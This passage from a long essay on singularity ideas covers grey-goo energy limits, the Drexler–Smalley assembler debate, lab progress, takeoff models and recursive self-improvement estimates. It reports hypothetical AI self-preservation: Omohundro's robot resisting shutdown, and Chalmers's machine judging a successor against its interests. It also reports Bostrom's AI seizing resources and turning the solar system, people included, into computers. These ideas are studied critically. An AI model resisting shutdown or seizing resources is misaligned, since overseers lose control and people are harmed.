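| 12 °C | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Drexler considered 0.1 MJ per kilogram possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it. Plants and other organisms use about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix.

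Freitas concluded that replicators trying to stay unnoticed would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere, which would leave time to detect and stop them. If their makers did not care about being noticed, replicators could finish in less than a month, even at 100 MJ per kilogram, by heating the Earth's surface to the boiling point. He thought they were very unlikely to arise by accident, because building a machine able to digest every kind of organism would take a long and deliberate effort.

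Scarce elements could slow replicators further. The machine designs available in 2000 contained about 4 to 8 percent sulphur by weight, compared with 0.2 percent in the human body. Collecting enough sulphur might therefore make a replicator take up to 41 times as long to copy itself, though a better design might use less sulphur.

Rock is even less promising, because it contains almost no usable energy. Freitas calculated that natural radioactivity in the crust supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, whereas nanorobots would need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. Their energy would have to come from elsewhere. At 100 MJ per kilogram, rebuilding a rocky asteroid one kilometre across would take about 1.3 × 10^20 joules. If the asteroid were at the Earth's distance from the Sun, the sunlight falling on it would take almost 4,000 years to supply that much. Finishing in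 one year would require about 3,000 square kilometres of perfectly efficient solar collectors. Assemblers that could copy themselves in 1,000 seconds would be idle nearly all the time for lack of power.

### Fingers, enzymes and water

Freitas calculated what assemblers could do if they existed, but the chemist Richard Smalley thought they never would. Smalley had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), an article for *Scientific American*, he asked how soon Drexler's robots would arrive and wrote that the simple answer was "never."

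Smalley's "fat fingers" objection was that an assembler would need more manipulators than could fit around a reaction site. In an ordinary reaction, he argued, five to fifteen atoms near the site move in a complicated pattern within a region about a nanometre across, and an assembler would have to control all of them. His "sticky fingers" objection was that atoms would bond to the manipulator, which could not then release them in the right place.

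In an open letter that Baum printed in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without them. An assembler would position whole reactive molecules, and the atoms in each would stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he asked where the assembler would get its enzymes and how it would repair them. He said that enzymes work only in water and that biology cannot make crystals of silicon, steel or most other materials of modern technology. If Drexler meant an enzyme-like chemistry that works without water, Smalley wanted to know what it was.

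Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Machines would bring the molecules together in the right position, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, engineers could choose a different one. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. He expected the list of reactions that work reliably to be "very, very short".

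Smalley's claim about water was too strong. In 1984, Aleksey Zaks and Alexander Klibanov showed that an enzyme from pigs worked in organic solvents containing almost no water, even at 100 °C. Chemists also make many materials without enzymes. Drexler wrote in a June 2004 letter, reported in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis requires water.

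But Drexler did not fully answer the question about reactions. Ribosomes show that molecular machines can build proteins in water, but a machine that builds diamond in a vacuum would need different tools and reactions. Drexler cited calculations in *Nanosystems* but had no working device. Smalley never showed that there were too few reliable reactions for a machine to build its own parts.

In 2008 Freitas and Merkle published a computer study of nine tool tips that, according to their calculations, could build diamond and more of the same tips. The study is the best answer so far to Smalley's challenge, but it is still a simulation, and the tips are only a small part of a complete factory.

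### Gears in a storm

The physicist Richard Jones raised a different objection in *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), an article for *Physics World*. He argued that Drexler's machines resemble ordinary engineering shrunk to a scale where it works badly. A tiny submarine in the bloodstream would move as if through an extremely thick liquid. Molecules would constantly knock it about and bend its parts, and it would probably stick to the first surface it touched.

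Cells use these effects. Random motion brings their molecules together, and matching sticky surfaces hold the right ones in place. Proteins do mechanical work by changing shape, so they need no gears or bearings. Jones concluded that engineers should borrow parts from cells or imitate them with soft synthetic materials. He also doubted that anyone could outdo billions of years of evolution, so he saw little reason to worry about grey goo.

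The random motion is easy to estimate. If a part has stiffness s, heat moves its tip by a typical distance of

√(kT / s)

At room temperature, heat makes an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre move by about 0.02 nanometres. An arm a hundred times softer moves by 0.2 nanometres, which is more than the 0.15 nanometres between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. Only the stiff arm can therefore target one atom without hitting its neighbour, which is why Drexler wanted to build with diamond rather than protein.

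A comment on *The hard limits of hard nanotech* adds that scanning probe microscopes, which move a sharp tip over a surface, have positioned atoms precisely at room temperature for decades. Jones's strongest examples also involve water, whereas Drexler's later factories would work in a vacuum. But the microscopes do not show that a tiny arm could be as precise, because their tips are attached to large, heavy instruments. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, an assembler might need an arm only 200 or 300 nanometres long, and nobody has built one stiff enough.

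Some accounts overstated Jones's claim. When *IEEE Spectrum* published Jones (2008), *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, the magazine's contents page carried the claim that tiny medical robots "violate the laws of physics", according to Foresight Institute's *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology*. In 2004 Jones had written that Drexler's approach probably contradicts no physical law but is the least likely to deliver results.

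The US National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) took a similarly open position. It found that molecular self-assembly, in which parts come together on their own, already works for materials and simple devices, but that errors are a major obstacle to making complex products. Simple self-assembly can't correct mistakes, so the chance of a fatal one grows with the number of parts. At one mistake per million atoms, each billion-atom copy of Drexler's replicator would contain about a thousand mistakes. At one per billion, about 37 percent of the copies would be perfect. Drexler expected assemblers to need error correction, which cells use to copy DNA with less than one mistake in 100 billion steps.

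The council found no fundamental barrier to patterning a surface atom by atom. But to manufacture large objects, assemblers would have to work very fast, make very few errors and waste almost no energy. Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* quotes the council's conclusion that the reliability of such systems is very hard to predict and that the experiments needed to support a prediction did not seem to exist. The council recommended experiments that could test the theory.

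### What laboratories have built

By October 2026, no laboratory had built a molecular assembler. In 1986, Drexler expected the technology within "ten to fifty years", or by 2036 at the latest.

Atom-by-atom construction has proved that Smalley's objections do not always hold. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues used the tip of a microscope to pull a single atom out of a silicon surface, then put an atom back into the gap. The tip released the atom, and no other fingers were needed. In 2012 Martin Fuechsle and colleagues made a transistor whose working part is one phosphorus atom, which they placed by removing selected hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface.

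These methods work only on flat, extremely clean surfaces and with a few elements. They are also slow. At one atom per second, a microscope would need about 32 years to place the billion atoms of Drexler's replicator. The microscope also cannot build a copy of itself.

DNA machines are better at making many copies of a structure at once. Paul Rothemund showed in 2006 that about 200 short strands can fold a long strand of DNA into almost any flat shape. In 2010 Hongzhou Gu and colleagues built a programmable assembly line in which a DNA device walked past three stations and collected gold particles in any of eight combinations.

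DNA structures can reproduce in a limited way. In 2017 Xiaojin He and colleagues reported pairs of DNA rafts that served as templates for new pairs and doubled in number with each cycle of temperature changes and ultraviolet light. But the researchers had to supply the single rafts, which are by far the most complicated part of the product.

Protein design has improved the most. In 1986 Drexler compared predicting how a protein folds to a jigsaw puzzle without a picture, in which false starts could take many lifetimes. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved this problem for single proteins, and other AI systems now design new proteins that fold as intended. In 2022 Alexis Courbet and colleagues designed protein axles and rings that fit together. Nothing drives the rings, so they seem to turn at random. Enzymes can do more than Smalley thought. In 2016 Jennifer Kan and colleagues used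 artificial selection to produce an enzyme that bonds carbon to silicon, which no known organism does.

This is the first step on Drexler's path, but cells or cell extracts still have to make the proteins. AI also probably could not design an assembler as quickly. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over decades, and no similar collection exists for reactions performed by a mechanical arm. Quantum mechanical calculations could supply some of the missing data, but only experiments would reveal the mistakes in them.

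Self-reconfiguring robots are the closest large-scale technology to Kurzweil's foglets and programmable matter. In 2005 Victor Zykov and colleagues built a robot of four cubes that could assemble a copy of itself in two and a half minutes. The robot could not make the motor and computer chip in each cube, and the researchers had to place new cubes within its reach. Michael Rubenstein and colleagues later had 1,024 small robots arrange themselves into shapes, but they could not build anything.

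Bacteria remain the smallest machines that can copy all their own parts from simple chemicals, but unlike an assembler, they cannot build whatever a user asks for. Engineers have so far achieved precision, programmability and limited self-copying in separate systems, but an assembler would need all three in one machine.

### Which mergers need assemblers

Human-machine merger can begin without assemblers, since ordinary factories can make implants and electrodes. Kurzweil's nanobots for the brain might not require assemblers either. In 2020 Marc Miskin and colleagues used chip-making methods to produce more than a million walking robots on one wafer. The robots are less than a tenth of a millimetre long but still much too large for a capillary, and shrinking them would not solve the problems of power, control and safety inside a brain.

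Embedded intelligence needs assemblers even less. Chip factories already make sensors and processors cheaply enough to put them in roads, buildings and household goods. Only the most extreme versions, such as foglet furniture or dust that produces an aircraft on request, depend on a new kind of construction.

Whether matter conversion requires assemblers depends on what the builders want to make. Lloyd's and Kurzweil's figures for solid matter require every atomic nucleus to store at least one bit. No ordinary factory can arrange matter that precisely, so this kind of computronium would require assemblers or something equally capable.

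A cruder conversion might use Drexler's clanking replicators, robots that could mine an asteroid and turn it into conventional computers, solar collectors and more robots. Drexler mentions NASA-sponsored studies in which such a system would import its most complicated parts from Earth. It would not need a chip factory in space, but its growth would depend on those imports. It would also grow much more slowly than a population of assemblers. Assemblers that doubled every 1,000 seconds would complete the 66 doublings needed to reach Kurzweil's 10^27 kilograms in 18 hours, if energy and heat were no obstacle. If a complex of factories took a year to build another, the same 66 doublings would take 66 years.

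## How takeoff accounts parted from merger accounts, 2007 to today

Between 2007 and 2018, several writers separated Good's idea of a loop in which machines design better machines from the other ideas called "singularity". This loop may need nothing new at first, because a program can write a better program for existing computers, whereas factories that copy themselves need ore, energy and room to grow. Most of these writers had little interest in merging minds with matter, and they usually treated it as a danger when they discussed it.

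### One word, many claims

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), complained that people were mashing three separate theories into "Singularity paste". In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (MIRI, 2007), he gave each theory a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date future inventions |
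| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than humans will make the future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent can predict anything about it |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can create still smarter minds | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, until physical limits intervene |

The core claims support each other, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong ones conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law to 2099 and expects superhuman AI along the way. On the event-horizon view, nobody can describe the world after that AI arrives. The forecast also assumes that chips will keep improving at the pace of human engineers after much faster minds have taken over the work. Kurzweil's route to saturation has this second problem because it assumes a century or more of steady doublings after 2045.

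Yudkowsky's three schools do not include merger. He mentions brain-computer interfaces, but only as one way to get a smarter designer.

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might overtake the rest of the world. He argued that human and chimpanzee brains are much alike, yet only humans built cities, so a small change in design can have enormous effects. Hanson thought human success came mostly from sharing and accumulating innovations. He expected AI to need many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, which firms would buy, copy and trade, so no small team could get far ahead of everyone else. He also expected brain emulations, or software copies of particular human brains, to arrive before AI designed from scratch.

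In Hanson's economic models, which Anders Sandberg summarised in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), the economy doubles in months once machines can replace human workers. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more about whether one project or the whole economy would take off than about speed.

Sandberg found nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. The closest to merger is a "phase transition" to a new form of organisation, which he associates with Teilhard among others. Single cells, for example, joined to form animals and took on specialised roles. He notes that the idea is mostly qualitative. Without a detailed model of the parts that are joining, it gives no way to estimate how fast the change would happen.

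The growth theories are easier to compare, because many of them reduce to one equation:

X′ = gX^φ

Here X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is the rate at which it grows, and g is a constant. Growth is slower than exponential if φ is below 1 and exponential if φ equals 1. If φ is above 1, X reaches infinity at a definite date. Sandberg thinks a model can be useful even if it contains an infinity. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, and they mark where the theory stops applying.

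He also found that Kurzweil's mathematics leaves out a feedback that Kurzweil's own argument suggests, in which more knowledge brings more resources for computing. Kurzweil assumes that these resources grow independently of what people learn, which gives "double" exponential growth that stays finite. With the feedback, the same equations would reach infinity at a definite date.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had modelled such a feedback loop in 1985. AI systems join the community of computer scientists, and a fixed annual budget buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. The larger the community becomes, the faster the price falls. If computing power per dollar would take four years to double with the original community alone, and the budget initially buys as much research capacity each year as that whole community has, the model reaches infinity in about four and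 a half years. With a hundredth of the budget, it still takes only about 21 years. The model leaves out the possibility that research gets harder, which later became the main point of dispute.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers set out the takeoff argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where it fails. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His premises are:

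1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also assumes no "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. An opponent can reply that evolution needed extraordinary luck or a history too complex to repeat. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before 2040, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

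The second premise depends on how people first create AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, since doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because a perfect copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original, though it could run faster. Machine learning is a better candidate, since researchers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. This part of the argument has held up, because the leading systems of 2026 come from machine learning and developers have repeatedly improved them in both ways.

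Chalmers's third premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent.

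His evidence for the thesis is that small differences between people can lead to very large differences in what they design. Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person invents nothing of importance. This example is suggestive at best, because Turing's work depended on his teachers, his colleagues and several centuries of mathematics as well as his intelligence.

Chalmers also shows that the argument does not need a general measure of intelligence. It needs only some ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise along with it. He regards it as an open question whether other abilities would rise, since programming might improve enormously without making machines much better at medicine or diplomacy. But he thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation. People may decide not to build such machines, or a machine may conclude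 that a more powerful successor would be against its own interests.

Merger has a minor role in Chalmers's account. He counts people with brain implants as partly artificial, so sufficiently intelligent ones would qualify as AI+. But as long as they keep a biological core, its speed and architecture may limit them. He therefore suspects that enhancing brains would be "at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion". In Kurzweil's account, by contrast, people's thinking moves gradually onto machinery, and they remain part of the process throughout.

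### Fast does not mean discontinuous

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom put the speed of a takeoff into a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. At first the effort comes from human researchers, but after a "crossover" point most of it comes from the system itself. If effort then grows in proportion to the system's intelligence, that intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance stays constant, linearly when recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence, and faster than exponentially when recalcitrance falls.

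Bostrom thought that a takeoff, if one occurred, would probably be explosive. The formula cannot show this by itself, because nobody knows how recalcitrance will change as machines improve. It mainly separates how hard someone is trying from how hard the problem is, which people tend to confuse.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that change would be very fast but expected it to be continuous. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. Since many companies are trying to build powerful AI, he expected that one of them would probably build a slightly worse version first, and that this version would already transform the economy. He answered the comparison with chimpanzees by saying that evolution had not been selecting for technological ability, whereas developers try to make AI useful at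 every stage.

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, and the world economy now grows by about 3 percent. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he says the dispute is mostly about what the world will look like before very powerful AI exists. He expects it to look strange already, while supporters of a fast takeoff expect it to look much more ordinary.

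AI Impacts extended Paul Christiano's definition of slow takeoff to economic history by asking whether every doubling in n years had followed a complete doubling in 4n years or less. Hanson's research suggests that abrupt changes have happened before. Sandberg reports Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting era, 909 years in the farming era and 6.3 years in the industrial era. Each shift between eras took less time than a typical doubling in the earlier era. Another shift of that size could take the economy from doubling in years to doubling in weeks, leaving little time for a four-year doubling in between. However, three eras are a very small sample, and the early figures are rough estimates.

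The speed and continuity of a takeoff can vary independently. GPT-4 came out almost three years after GPT-3. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes a fast takeoff as one in which an AI might make that much progress every day. If the progress came in many small steps, the takeoff would be extremely fast but continuous. A laboratory could also find one trick that gave it ten years' worth of progress overnight and then improve at the old rate, which would be a discontinuity without a fast takeoff. Kurzweil also denies that there will be a discontinuity, so continuity does not distinguish his account from Christiano's.

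World output may also be a poor way to detect a takeoff. It rises only after businesses adopt a technology, regulators allow it and suppliers build what it needs. An AI system could become dangerous to its developers while GDP still looked normal. Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

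### The feedback loop in numbers

A simple model shows how much depends on the difficulty of research. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured so that S doubles when the same computers can do twice as much useful work. Let r be the return to research, meaning the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles once. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software means proportionately more research, and the growth rate of S is

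growth rate = k × S^(r − 1)

where k is a constant. The time that S takes to double is therefore proportional to S^(1 − r). With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, times as long as the one before. With r = 0.8, it takes 1.15 times as long. The last two columns give the total time, counted in units of the first doubling.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) |
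|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 | 101 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 7.2 |

For r = 1.2, the sum 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 and so on never exceeds about 7.7, so in the model infinitely many doublings take less than eight times as long as the first. If the first takes six months, a millionfold improvement takes about three and a half years. With r = 0.8, the same improvement takes about fifty years, which gives people decades to respond.

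The difference would be hard to see early on. The first three doublings take 2.6 units of time with r = 1.2 and 3.5 units with r = 0.8. Noisy measurements could easily hide that gap, so researchers might not know which path they were on until the loop had run for a while.

Real software cannot improve forever, so r must eventually fall. The model also leaves out how quickly ideas get harder to find. In a more general version, r = 1 is still the dividing line, but that rate affects how much shorter or longer each doubling takes than the last. The model also assumes that AI does every part of the research. If people still have to do one necessary part, their speed limits overall progress.

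### Merger, conversion and takeoff side by side

The following table compares the three processes.

| | Human-machine merger | Matter conversion | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| What grows | The share of people's thinking that runs on machinery | The mass and energy that computers use | AI capability, including skill at AI research |
| What drives it | Medical need, and demand for greater ability | Factories or assemblers that copy themselves | AI systems that help to design better ones |
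| Shape of the curve | Probably an S-curve, as in the adoption of other technologies | Exponential while material and energy last; in space, eventually no faster than the cube of time | Slower than exponential, exponential or faster, depending on r, and then a limit |
| Physical change required | Devices in or on the body | Dismantling asteroids or planets | None at first; possibly more chips and power stations later |
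| Place of humans | Part of the new mind | Owners, bystanders or raw material | Designers at first, then perhaps only supervisors |
| What would count against it | Implants that never help a healthy person more than an ordinary computer does | Factories that cannot copy themselves without outside help, or too little use for the extra computing | A return to research that stays below 1 after AI does most of the research |

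The third row's limit on conversion in space comes from Sandberg. A civilisation spreading at the speed of light can reach a volume proportional only to the cube of its travel time, so exponential growth has to end.

The feedback model gives a rough timetable for a takeoff without merger. A company might run 100,000 copies of a research program on chips it already owns, with r = 1.2. If the first doubling takes three months, its software would become about 1,000 times better in 17 months.

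Matter conversion can also happen without takeoff. Robots on a large asteroid could follow a fixed blueprint for building more robots and a standard model of computer. If their number doubled every year, each robot would have about a billion descendants after thirty years, and the asteroid would contain a vast amount of computing hardware, but the last computer would be no better than the first. Human-machine merger doesn't require takeoff either. Cochlear implants have connected electronics to the auditory nerves of about a million people without making any of them better at designing implants.

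Vinge had covered both possibilities in 2010 when he wrote that people might "create (or become)" creatures that surpass them. The risks are quite different, because a person who becomes such a creature at least starts with human values, which would have to be built into a created one.

### How conversion became a danger

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off unless its designers took great care, because it cannot win games while it is off. It would also try to get more hardware, because extra computing helps it find better moves. Nobody would have to give it a desire for power or survival, since both are useful for winning at chess.

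Bostrom generalised this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that almost any final goal gives it a reason to acquire resources. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he applied the argument to computronium. In his example, an AI with the goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, turns the solar system, including the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware.

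This physically resembles Kurzweil's saturation, but Kurzweil's computers carry on human civilisation, while Bostrom's carry out a calculation that continues after everyone who cared about it is dead. A machine whose goal is to have as much computing as possible would still have reason to take the biosphere, even though Kurzweil assures Molly that it is too small to be worth taking, because even a tiny gain is still a gain. The machine could also destroy life on Earth without touching the planet, by putting enough collectors around the Sun to block its light.

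Chalmers reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. He wrote that if a superintelligence values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, people cannot expect to survive in the long run. He saw this as a reason to prefer systems based on humans, such as enhanced or emulated brains, which would probably start with familiar values. Merger thus returned to the discussion as a possible safety measure, although human values do not guarantee good behaviour.

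The inference from goals to conquest has several weak points. A resource can be useful without being worth the effort of getting it. A robot whose goal is to win tonight's game has no use for an asteroid that would take years to reach and rebuild. The argument is strongest for goals with no deadline and no upper limit. Bostrom replied that even a machine with the goal of making exactly a million paperclips might keep building equipment to check its count, since it could never be completely certain. But this assumes a machine that will use almost any amount of resources for a tiny gain in certainty, rather than one that stops when it is 99 percent sure.

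In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's claim, asking what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that such an agent would tend to preserve its desires, leave less to chance and keep more options open, but he found no general tendency to acquire resources. More resources do bring more options in many situations, so his result weakens Bostrom's argument without refuting it. Developers also do not choose goals at random, but train systems on human language and reward behaviour that people approve of, which could make the goals safer or merely make them look safer.

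If many AI systems have roughly equal power, they may do better by trading for resources than by seizing them, just as most companies do better by buying steel than by invading a country that makes it. A system that is far ahead of everyone else has less reason to trade. The danger therefore depends partly on how fast and how local the takeoff is, which Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued about.

### Is the loop strong enough?

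In 2025 Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research group Forethought estimated that r was between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of about 1.2. The feedback loop fades quickly at the low end of that range and leads to an explosion at the high end. They thought it more likely than not that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one.

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some writers mean any feedback from AI to AI research, while others require faster-than-exponential growth or full autonomy. By the loosest standard, recursive self-improvement has been happening for years. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI can do more and more of the research without any sustained process of improvement. *From Grind to Grasp*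 (2026) proposes a stricter test. A system must help build a successor that can make the next improvement more easily or get more improvement from the same resources, and this must continue from one system to the next.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress would still speed up if outside inputs, such as human researchers and training hardware, stopped growing. It would do so if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

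return to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × points of capability gained from better algorithms

They put the first number, r, at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the inputs to research have both been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, or about 6.5 points for every factor of 2.72, the unit they use in their calculations. Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration only if each extra point raises research effort by about 15 percent.

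Nobody has measured that percentage directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out, AI had no clear benefit for engineers. In a 2026 survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent a point, compounded.

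The product is then about 0.6, so in the simple feedback model each doubling would take about a third longer than the last. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold over those 16 points.

This result could easily be wrong. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer. If the true gain at Anthropic is less than fourfold, the loop is weaker than estimated. But some published estimates put algorithmic progress at tenfold a year. At that rate, with the same growth in research inputs, the return to research would be about 2 and the threshold would fall to 7 percent, so the same 9 percent would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

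The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and the current value is probably higher. In a METR note, two of the study's researchers say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What AI systems contribute to AI research

The AI companies' own figures show a steep rise in use. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the company previewed its coding agent. The figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), which also reports that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since an AI can easily write a long program where a good engineer would write a short one.

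Anthropic also measured judgement by comparing AI and human choices about how to proceed with research. Mythos Preview's choice was better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the 2025 models. This is closer to what a takeoff would require, but Anthropic was assessing its own product.

OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. A company chart, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Researchers presumably use the agents this much because they find them useful, but spending is an input. If the input grows a hundredfold and progress does not speed up in proportion, each unit of input yields less progress than before.

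METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and each 1 percent gain had taken people about 16 hours of work, much of it on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already optimised heavily. AI agents have so far made only small contributions to the contest. In company reports on other tests, the models tend to beat people at well-defined optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complicated debugging.

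An acceleration that relies on well-defined problems could stop early. Suppose AI can improve only the steps that account for half the computation used to train an AI. Even if those steps came to need no computation, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also describe a narrow version in which AI gets rapidly better at algorithms and mathematics while abilities that are harder to test improve slowly.

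Hardware may be another bottleneck. Some algorithmic improvements work much better in very large training runs, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips might run out of gains. A takeoff would then need more chips and factories as well as better software. Time can be a bottleneck too. In a July 2026 work for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Phil Trammell argued that limits on doing research in parallel could delay a singularity even after automation. For example, an experiment that takes three months would still take three months with a million more researchers.

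### Thorstad's case against the explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the whole argument rests on implausible assumptions about growth. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas become harder to find, that any necessary task that improves slowly will hold back the rest, and that physical resources are limited. He adds that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. For example, exponentially faster computers brought roughly linear improvements in chess programs. He concludes that Chalmers and Bostrom offer far too little evidence for the kind of growth their arguments require.

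His criticism of Chalmers is hard to answer, because the proportionality thesis rests on little more than the example of Turing. His point that ideas get harder to find is weaker. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. But the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort doubled only about four times. In the feedback model, that is a return to research of about 5. Although ideas became much harder to find, the return was still high enough for an explosion, if the chips themselves could have done the research.

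They could not, and transistor counts do not measure intelligence, so Thorstad's point about slow growth in intelligence is more serious. On the Epoch index, ten doublings of algorithmic efficiency, or roughly a thousandfold improvement in software, would add about 45 points if the present trend continued. That is nearly three times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting systems might be far better than today's, but the index does not define a score for superintelligence.

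## Spreading through the universe, and the evidence of the sky, 1979 to today

However intelligent a machine becomes, it needs energy and somewhere colder to send its heat. The longest-lived stars will burn out in about 10^14 years, so thinking forever would require making a finite store of energy last. Dyson (1979), in *Time Without End*, tried to work out how to do this.

Dyson assumed that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain and not on its material. He had no evidence for this and called it the working hypothesis of a philosophical optimist. If he is right, life could leave flesh behind and become, for example, a cloud of charged dust grains. He also assumed that a copy of a creature adapted to half the temperature would live at half the speed without noticing any difference. At temperature T, the creature's total experience and energy use are then proportional to

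experience: ∫ T dt

energy: ∫ T² dt

so each moment of experience costs less energy when the creature is colder.

Cooling is not enough by itself. The heat that the creature produces falls with T², but at very low temperatures the heat that a fixed amount of matter can radiate falls with T³. Below a certain temperature, the creature could no longer get rid of its heat. Dyson's solution was hibernation. The creature thinks for a while, then sleeps while its radiator catches up. If its temperature falls as t^(−a) and the fraction of time it spends awake falls at the same rate, the totals become

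experience: ∫ t^(−2a) dt

energy: ∫ t^(−3a) dt

For any value of a between 1/3 and 1/2, the first total is infinite and the second is finite. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on 6 × 10^30 joules. He compared this to eight hours of the Sun's output, but the Sun emits that much in a little over four hours.

He thought a collapsing universe would be much worse. The background radiation would get hotter as space shrank, and life would have to run hotter still. By his formulas, life could have infinite experience before the end only if it had infinite energy.

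The physicist Frank Tipler and the cosmologist John Barrow argued in a 1986 book that life could perform unlimited computation in a collapsing universe. According to Tipler's *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), gravitational energy is negative and falls without limit as the universe shrinks, which leaves unlimited positive energy for life to use. Life would steer the collapse so that light could travel around the universe infinitely many times before the end. As in Chalmers's example of ever faster generations of machines, infinitely many steps would fit into a finite time. Tipler called the final state the Omega Point, the name Teilhard had used for the convergence of human minds.

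### A universe that speeds up

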